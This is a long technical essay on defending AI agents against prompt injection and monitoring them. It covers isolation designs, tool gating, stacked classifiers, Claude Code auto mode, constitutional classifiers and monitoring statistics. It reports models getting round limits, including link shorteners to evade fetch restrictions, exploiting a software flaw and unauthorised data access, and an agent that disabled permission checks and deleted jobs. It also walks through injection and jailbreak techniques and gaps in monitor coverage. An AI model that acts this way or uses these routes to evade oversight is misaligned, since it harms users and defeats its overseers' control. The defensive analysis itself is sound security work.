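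Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinator as data, without affecting their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

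When a company divides one agent into several to satisfy the Rule of Two, an injection may still pass between them. For example, if the agent that reads strangers' email writes notes for an agent that can send messages, the notes may carry the injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this with two channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees. With this change, none of the test attacks succeeded. The guarantee still depends on tracking influences accurately, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect ones.

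### Six fixed designs

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six. All six follow the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Design | How it works | A suitable task for the mail assistant |
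|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Opening the invoice that a clerk asks for |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside text | Sending a daily digest to a named manager |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Finding the invoices among 2,000 messages |
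| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads outside text | Putting a summary into a draft without showing it to the model that has tools |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles outside text as data, as in CaMeL | Requests with several steps and conditions |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text that later steps don't need | Answering from a database after discarding the wording of the question |

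Each design still leaves an attacker some influence. A malicious message can make the map-reduce model answer "yes" when the answer is "no". In the plan-then-execute design, outside text can change what the digest contains, though not where it goes. The designs work best for tasks a company can describe in advance, so the company may need several designs for different parts of the same job.

### Changing the tools at each step

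A simpler approach is to choose the tools when a task begins. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an earlier defence in which a model lists the tools a request will need and the software removes the others. But if the assistant has to send a reply at the end of a task, it already has the send tool while it reads the stranger's email.

Iyer and Suresh Babu propose *risk-aware causal gating*, which chooses an agent's tools again at every step. Each tool has a contract, written beforehand, that lists the facts the tool needs, the facts it produces, its risk level, and any authorisation it requires. For example, sending an email might require confirmation of the recipient.

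The software then searches for the best route from the current situation to the user's goal. It gives each route a score,

total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps,

and prefers the lowest. A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets λ (lambda) according to how much it wants to avoid risk. In the experiments each step costs 1, so with λ at 2 a single high-risk step adds as much to the score as nine low-risk ones.

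The software gives the agent only the tools for the next step of the chosen route and withholds any risky tool that lacks the required authorisation. If no tools remain, the software offers one that could obtain the authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks a person for help. An agent asked to answer a colleague's email would get tools for searching, reading and drafting in turn, and would get the send tool only after the recipient has been confirmed.

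The main experiment used 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks, 80 of which were designed to encourage the use of a dangerous tool before it was authorised. The agent was a simple program rather than a language model, and it followed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it.

| Method | Risky tools visible per step, on average | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
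| All tools visible | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten tools chosen by keyword | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All tools usable at this step | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next necessary tool, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Seven language models gave the same result in a further test. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time with gating that ignored risk, and never with risk-aware gating.

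These zeros were almost guaranteed, because an agent can't call a tool that the software has withheld. The 25% also reflects the task design, since Iyer and Suresh Babu put a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks. With λ at 0.5, the search kept choosing those shortcuts, the gate blocked them, and the system completed only 89% of tasks. When attackers could forge the authorisation, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time, so the gate protected no better than the method that ignored risk.

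Authorisation may be difficult to define outside a simulation. In this benchmark, an agent can confirm the recipient of a reply by reading the original email, because the software takes the address from verified message data. That establishes who sent the email, but not whether the company should send that person a contract. Once the send tool is available, the gate doesn't check what the agent writes or attaches. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge this limit and have not yet tested the method on a benchmark that others designed.

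### Does gating remove too much?

People want agents for their ability to handle tasks that nobody has specified in detail. A system that fixes the plan in advance or hides most of the tools may remove that ability along with the danger. The measured losses partly support this objection.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. It reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent couldn't add a step when a search result showed that the task needed one.

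Less rigid defences let agents complete more tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against an attacker that revised its text over six rounds. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. So did ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value to the user. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a planned set of actions, reduced task completion by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

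Defences that leave all the tools in place don't necessarily let an agent complete more tasks than restricting its tools would. The classifiers PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. They were less secure than Progent. With GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28.0% against PIGuard and 7.7% against Progent.

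The objection is most convincing for open-ended requests. Ma and colleagues distinguished fully specified tasks, in which the user states the action, from open-ended ones, in which outside text determines it, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of open-ended tasks and 43.3% of fully specified ones. The defences Progent and DRIFT kept the open-ended rate at or below 11%, partly because they often allowed only read-only tools, which let an agent read the to-do list but not do much of what is on it. Even so, on a second benchmark with more varied work, adaptive attacks got past Progent in 15.8% of open-ended tasks.

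Zou and colleagues argue that enforced limits can make agents more useful, because operators who trust the limits will grant broader permissions. This is plausible for the mail assistant. The company might let it read every department's mail if it couldn't send anything, but refuse if the only protection was an instruction not to send.

Another objection is that better models will make gating unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to block dangerous actions, and none of 720 injection attempts in 72 scenarios succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample, about 4% of all such scenarios could still be breakable. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could detect a malicious software package if running it were part of a project's instructions. He still prefers to run agents without access to data or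 tools that could cause harm.

The mail assistant can do much of its work under tight limits on its tools and data. It can sort messages, extract invoice details and write internal summaries without sending anything outside the company. Answering a customer's question about a contract is harder because it requires the customer's text, a private file and an outgoing message. The company can limit the damage by opening only that customer's file and sending the reply only to the address on record. A hijacked assistant could then disclose little that the customer wasn't entitled to see, but it could still send a false answer in the company's name, so the company also needs a safeguard that checks the content of each reply.

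## Stacked safeguards and whether they fail independently

A classifier that checks the mail assistant's replies will sometimes miss a false one. Companies usually accept this because they expect another safeguard to catch the replies it misses. The second safeguard will catch fewer of them if the two tend to miss the same attacks.

A hidden instruction in an email typically has to get past three layers. The first is a check on incoming content, which inspects the email before the model reads it. Anthropic calls its version a *prompt injection probe*. In Claude Code, the probe leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning that the model should stick to what the user asked for. The second layer is the model's refusal. If the model obeys anyway, it requests a tool, and the third layer, a check on outgoing actions, determines whether the tool runs. That check may be a fixed rule, such as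 the supplier list, or a classifier that estimates whether the action is dangerous.

### The product rule

Suppose the incoming check misses an attack with probability a, and the outgoing check misses one with probability b. If either check can stop an attack, the attack succeeds only when both miss:

P(both miss) = a × P(outgoing check misses, given that the incoming check missed).

If the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by the incoming check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the outgoing check, the last term is b and the probability is a × b. This is the *product rule*. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, and a third would reduce that to 0.1%.

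The product rule fails when the classifiers share a weakness. Suppose 80 of 1,000 malicious emails are in a language that was rare in both classifiers' training data. Both classifiers miss all 80, and each also misses 20 of the other 920. Each therefore misses 100 emails, or 10%, and the product rule predicts that 10 will get past both. In fact about 80 do, so the second classifier stops only about 20 of the 100 emails that the first one missed. An attacker who finds out about the weakness can get every email through by writing in that language.

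Unless the layers fail independently, a designer can be sure only that the stack misses no more attacks than its best layer does. Even that assumes the layers don't interfere with one another.

### What the published results show

Anthropic's July tests of Opus 4.8 with thinking show how much the benefit of safeguards can vary. The last column gives the rate with safeguards as a share of the rate without them.

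| Test | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded without them | Attempts that succeeded with them | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| Coding | Probes only | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Computer use | Probes only | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |

The browser test used auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The other two tests had no such classifier.

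The attackers also differed. Gray Swan's Shade program carried out the attacks in coding and computer use, while professional red-teamers did so in the browser. Anthropic says the attacks in the September version of the browser test came from testing against Opus 4.7 and were then applied to newer models. It describes all these attackers as learning from the model's responses, but doesn't say that any of them practised against the safeguards. The browser result could therefore reflect better safeguards, attacks poorly suited to beating them, or both.

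Anthropic states that auto mode's two layers "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. This means an attack must get past both, but attacks that beat the probe could still be more likely than others to beat the classifier. The table doesn't settle whether failures are independent either, because its last column estimates how often the safeguards miss attacks that the model would have obeyed, and a test of independence would also need their miss rate on attacks that the model resists.

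Safeguards can also reduce the number of successful attempts without protecting more scenarios. With probes on, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 8 of the 14 computer-use scenarios, compared with 7 without probes. In the earlier test of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

For Mythos 5 in coding, the probes barely changed the share of attempts that succeeded, which went from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 to 33 of 8,000 attempts. The number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, but the probes probably didn't cause the increase, since a model's output varies between runs and the numbers are small. There is no sign that the probes helped with Mythos 5, although in the same test they cut the rate for Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% and its broken scenarios from 13 to 4.

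The September coding results provide a better test of independence because the numbers are much larger. If the probes failed independently of the model, they should let through about the same share of successful attacks whichever model they protected. With Gray Swan's stronger attacker, they did not:

| Model, with thinking | Without probes | With probes | Share remaining | Scenarios broken with probes |
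|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% | 39 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% | 35 of 40 |

One explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resisted the cruder attacks, and the ones that still worked on it were also hard for the probes to detect. The models may also respond differently to the probe's warning, and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests meant for the Fable models, which may have affected their results. Whatever the cause, a company can't measure a safeguard's benefit on one model and assume it will be the same on another. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four without probes, but Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate with them.

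However, the results of an older browser test by Anthropic were roughly what independence predicts. The company's improved safeguards let through between 14% and 20% of successful attacks on each of four models. How much the failures overlap seems to depend on the attacks and the safeguards, so a company has to measure the overlap for its own system. It can run the same attacks with each safeguard on alone and then with all of them on, and compare the combined miss rate with the product of the separate miss rates.

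### Auto mode

The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is the most direct attempt to make two layers fail separately. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says Anthropic introduced it because users were approving 93% of permission prompts and had often stopped paying attention. Ordinary code first lets through requests that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote the post.

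The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results because planted instructions arrive in them. It also removes the agent's own explanations, since a hijacked agent could write a persuasive excuse. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send a project's secret keys to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the tool call that would send the keys, which the user didn't ask for. The text that misled the agent therefore can't directly mislead the classifier.

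The agent and the classifier can still share a weakness, because both interpret what the user wrote. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If the agent and the classifier both interpret the request too broadly, neither will prevent the overwrite.

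The classifier has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
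| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. A stack in which any layer can block misses fewer attacks, but the layers' false alarms add up. Two independent checks that each block 1% of harmless actions would together block almost 2%.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real cases in which an agent overstepped. But there were only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

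An agent can also try again after a block. Auto mode tells the agent to find a safer approach, and hands the session to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If nobody is available, auto mode ends the session. If each attempt at a data leak had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 16%.

The classifier has since improved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

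The same post has rare data on two safeguards tested on the same cases. In a study of human approval, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command, and Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode. Auto mode missed 116 and the testers missed 910. If the failures were independent, about 100 commands would have gotten past both, but 110 did. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that commands that were hard for auto mode's classifier were also hard for people. The number that got past both is close to the prediction mainly because the testers caught few commands of either kind.

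Trajectory Labs' independent test, in which none of 720 injection attempts beat auto mode, gives little evidence of how well auto mode stops attacks, because almost none succeeded without it. The test made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average, or about two of 2,160. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, a reviewer in its Codex coding agent, which reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. About 31% of the attacks that would have succeeded without the reviewer therefore still did, though OpenAI has since released a new version of it.

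The attacks in that test had been optimised against Opus 4.7, and an attacker who practises against a complete system may find one attack that defeats all its layers. Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 and auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time. Willison later added that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. The attack misled the agent about its environment, so training a model to refuse planted instructions does little to stop it.

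### Constitutional classifiers

The layers around a chatbot defend against a different attacker, a user who wants a harmful reply. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, in which one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's reply.

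Those two layers shared a weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could disguise a request so that the prompt looked harmless to one classifier and the reply looked harmless to the other. The harm was apparent only to someone who read both. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

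An *exchange classifier* replaced the pair. It evaluates the reply together with the prompt as the model writes the reply. In auto mode, Anthropic does the reverse and hides most of the conversation from the classifier. The difference makes sense because sending secret keys to a stranger is suspicious whatever led to it, but a reply full of code words can't be understood without the prompt that defines them.

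The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap first stage in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no cost. In a trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. For these, the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

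This arrangement saves compute, but a harmful exchange never reaches the classifier if the linear probe gives it a low score. The probe therefore has to flag far more exchanges than the system will block.

| System | Computing cost compared with the original design | Serious weaknesses found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
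| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found no *universal jailbreak*, which in these tests meant an attack that worked on all eight questions.

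The savings are clear, but the gain in security is less certain. Even if the first and last systems in the table were equally easy to break per attempt, the last would look this much better by chance about 15% of the time. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

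The paper's evidence on overlap is more useful to other designers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the linear probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the results for every combination. Still, all three detectors were trained on similar examples, so the probe's advantage probably comes from using a different kind of evidence. A company choosing a second safeguard should probably look for one that works differently from the first, even if it is less accurate alone.

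### When a safeguard causes harm

The final system refused 0.05% of real queries, or one in 2,000. The 0.073% in the table, from a newer version of the old design, is a fairer comparison than the 0.38% refused by the 2025 system. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful. Refusals of harmless queries matter most to people such as biologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the linear probe alone, it flagged legitimate scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

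When a model refuses, the user at least knows it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a safeguard that Anthropic announced with Fable 5, which would have weakened the model's help with developing frontier AI without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. A user who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately made worse may rely on it, or waste time looking for a mistake of their own.

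Safeguards can also interfere with one another. When Anthropic's hacking classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 takes over. That model is less able to help a malicious user but easier to hijack. In September's browser test without injection safeguards, it took over in about 120 (11%) of the attempts on Fable 5.1. Twenty of those attacks (about 17%) succeeded, compared with fewer than 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the session itself. The only attack that got past auto mode in that test also came after a switch to Opus 4.8.

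Part of this difference may arise because the classifier picks out the more dangerous attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the switch did not change Fable 5.1's failure rate. Anthropic says the successful browser attacks were all in low-severity scenarios and that it is working on how its classifiers interact. But the browser results suggest that a safeguard against jailbreaks can make hijacks more likely, and a company that tested each safeguard separately would miss this.

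Willison quotes Rehberger's account of a few runs in which auto mode's classifier allowed a command that started malware. Claude then detected the malware and tried to stop it, but the classifier denied that command. A likely reason is that the classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it had no evidence that the process was malicious, only a request to shut down something the user hadn't mentioned. Withholding tool results protects the classifier from planted instructions, but it also withholds the facts that would justify an emergency action.

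The company should have a way to stop the agent without relying on the agent or the classifier. For the mail assistant, a staff member could cancel its credentials and shut down the computer it runs on, regardless of either model's output. Letting the agent bypass the classifier in an emergency would be a poor solution, because a hijacked agent could falsely claim an emergency.

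## Monitoring for the failures that get through

Staff can shut down the mail assistant in an emergency only if they know about the emergency. *Monitoring* means that a program or a person examines what an agent has done and raises an alarm if something is wrong, and that somebody then stops the agent, repairs the damage or fixes the weakness. Logs that nobody reads and alarms sent to an unattended inbox do not count as monitoring.

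A blocking safeguard, such as auto mode's classifier or a reference monitor, decides before an action runs, so a correct decision prevents the harm. Monitoring usually examines actions that have already run, so it can take longer and use more evidence, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without interrupting the user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the company's "asynchronous monitoring" and "blocking interventions" separately for this reason.

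One detector can both block an action and trigger a wider response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The last two steps deal with whatever the agent might have tried after the blocked call.

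### Live and delayed review

*Live monitoring* examines an agent's actions while the task is still running. *Delayed monitoring* examines the records anywhere from minutes to months afterwards. If a hijacked mail assistant starts sending out contracts, a live monitor might end the session after the first one. A delayed review would happen only after all the contracts had been sent, but it could use a slower and more capable model and compare the session with everything else that happened that week.

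The company also has to decide how much activity to examine at once. Some actions are suspicious on their own, such as emailing the payroll file to a stranger. Others are suspicious only as part of a pattern. For example, an attacker might send the mail assistant 40 enquiries from different addresses, each with slightly different hidden text, before one works. In each of the first 39 sessions the assistant only answers an enquiry, so a reviewer has to compare sessions to notice the repeated attempts.

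Attacks on a model's developer can also be spread across many requests. According to the security weblog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic looks across requests partly because someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon can divide the work into requests that each look harmless. Another reason is that someone with a stolen account can use it against the customer who owns it, and Anthropic caught several such attacks only by examining many requests over time. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) notes that AI gives attackers more speed and reach at every stage of an operation, so a review of one conversation may reveal only one stage.

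### What to record

To reconstruct a hijack, investigators need to know what the model read, what it did, and what it had permission to do. For the mail assistant, the company should record:

- the user's request and the account that the agent was working for
- the exact text that the model received at each step, including hidden text, and where each part came from
- every tool call in full, with its result and any safeguard's decision
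- the versions of the model, its instructions, its permissions and the policy
- anything the agent saved to memory or passed to another agent
- the times of these events, and an identifier that links them to one session

The exact text the model received matters because it may differ from the conversation the user remembers. In Summer Yue's case, a log of the original conversation would include her instruction to wait for approval, but only a log of the text the model received would show that the software had dropped it.

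The agent must not be able to edit these records or switch off the logging, and the company should check that nothing else does either by accident. The blog post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these agents deleted many computing jobs. People discovered the problem because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

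A gap in the records can also hide the failure of another safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers. According to the post, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags. Anthropic could review the traffic later, using another classifier, only because it had kept transcripts. Apart from deliberate security tests, that review flagged 62 transcripts, in which Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

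### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. A monitor flags 90% of the malicious calls and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, let π be the share of calls that are malicious, s the share of malicious calls that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless calls that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

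πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When π is this small, catching more attacks barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Raising s from 90% to 100% adds one true alarm a day to the thousand false ones. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 0.1% to about nine in a million. Even 0.1% may be optimistic, since auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test.

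At five minutes per alarm, examining 1,009 alarms takes 84 hours, a full day's work for about 11 people. The company could reduce this work by having a slower model first examine the whole session behind each alarm. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. The company could also monitor only calls that send money or data to a new recipient. Suppose there are 20,000 of these a day, including 8 of the 10 malicious calls.

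| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Malicious calls missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on all calls | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| One monitor and a second check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.9 |
| One monitor on the riskiest calls | 7.2 | 20 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Riskiest calls and a second check | 6.5 | 0.2 | 97% | 3.5 |

Both changes make the reviewers' work manageable but cause the company to miss more attacks. The second check may also do worse than it does in the table if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For instance, both might flag the ordinary work of a customer who tests networks for a living.

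Grouping alarms by account can help without narrowing the scope. Suppose the million calls come from 1,000 accounts that make 1,000 calls each. An innocent account then gets one false flag a day on average. If false flags occur independently, an innocent account has about a 0.4% chance of getting five or more in a day. A rule that alerts staff at five flags would therefore raise about four false alarms a day across all accounts. If the 10 malicious calls all come from one account, the rule will almost certainly catch it. If they come from the hijacked agents of 10 different customers, it will probably miss them all.

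Small companies have a milder version of the problem. If the mail assistant makes 5,000 tool calls a day, the same monitor raises about five false alarms a day, which a clerk could check in under half an hour. But with five hijacks a year, and one malicious call in each, the clerk would see about 400 false alarms for every real one, and many people would have stopped looking carefully by the time a real one came.

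Reviewers can become too quick to dismiss flags even when real problems are common. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic checked the tasks it uses to train models and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in use longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

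*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two searches for rare failures, which Anthropic had to run after its models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model might have had internet access, and it found the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. But it missed a set of transcripts in which models also had access. Anthropic noticed these in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

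The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The narrow search was faster, but its scope excluded the fourth incident. The broad search included it but flagged 2.3 million transcripts for every incident. Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring but weak evidence that there were no more. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so they may have been easier to find than an incident of an unfamiliar kind.

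### What Anthropic's routine monitoring covers

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. The weblog post on the *Risk Report* lists how much of each kind of traffic two automated monitors, both Claude models, examined:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
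| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Another automated stage removes likely false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers. According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all occurred in a kind of traffic of which the monitor examined 0.2%.

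Sampling at that rate can reveal common problems but will usually miss rare ones. If the monitor samples exchanges independently, it has a 0.2% chance of examining a harmful act confined to one exchange, and about an 18% chance of examining at least part of one that continues through 100 exchanges. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its delayed monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. OpenAI's reported coverage is broader. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

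### Rule-breaking without an attacker

This monitoring showed that the rate of Opus 5's attempts to get round security restrictions, including rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, was below 0.01%. Anthropic reports a comparable rate for Mythos 5 and, again, a rate below 0.01% for Mythos 5.1.

The rate is per monitored output, and an agent may produce hundreds of outputs during one task. If 0.01% of outputs contained an attempt, up to about 2% of tasks with 200 outputs would contain at least one, depending on how much the attempts cluster. The measured rate also excludes attempts the monitors missed, so if they caught half, the true rate would be twice as high.

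Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) gives examples of such attempts. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects.

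Low impact is only partly reassuring. An agent that gets round the limits on its fetch tool to finish a task has found a route that a hijacked agent could use to leak private data. The company therefore has reason to fix the fetch tool even if it is confident that the model had no bad intentions.

### METR's criticism

Outside reviewers have doubted how much Anthropic's monitoring can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident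 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Because readers cannot see the withheld examples, they cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Still, METR saw evidence that the public lacks, and that evidence made it more sceptical. The figure of fewer than 0.01% therefore shows that the monitors rarely found rule-breaking, but it is much weaker evidence that rule-breaking was rare.

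### Why response time matters

Monitoring can prevent harm only if the response comes before the harm is complete. The response time is the sum of the delay before an alarm, the time someone needs to decide what to do, and the time the system takes to stop.

Suppose a hijacked mail assistant sends out one private file every 10 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm after two minutes, a clerk takes 10 minutes to decide, and the system stops the assistant 35 seconds later. By then the assistant has sent about 75 files. Stopping it in five seconds instead of 35 would save three of them, while stopping it without waiting for the clerk would save about 60. If the company relied on reviewing its logs 16 hours later instead, it would lose more than 5,700.

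OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a system that reduces two of these delays. For research jobs, a central control can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models train without live internet access, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. A central control is especially useful when many agents go wrong together, as about 700 did in the Hugging Face incident.

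The 35 seconds begin with the order to halt, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem. Stopping the model's output may not stop a program that an agent has already started on another computer. The limit applies to OpenAI's research jobs, so a customer who builds an agent on its models still needs a way to stop that agent.

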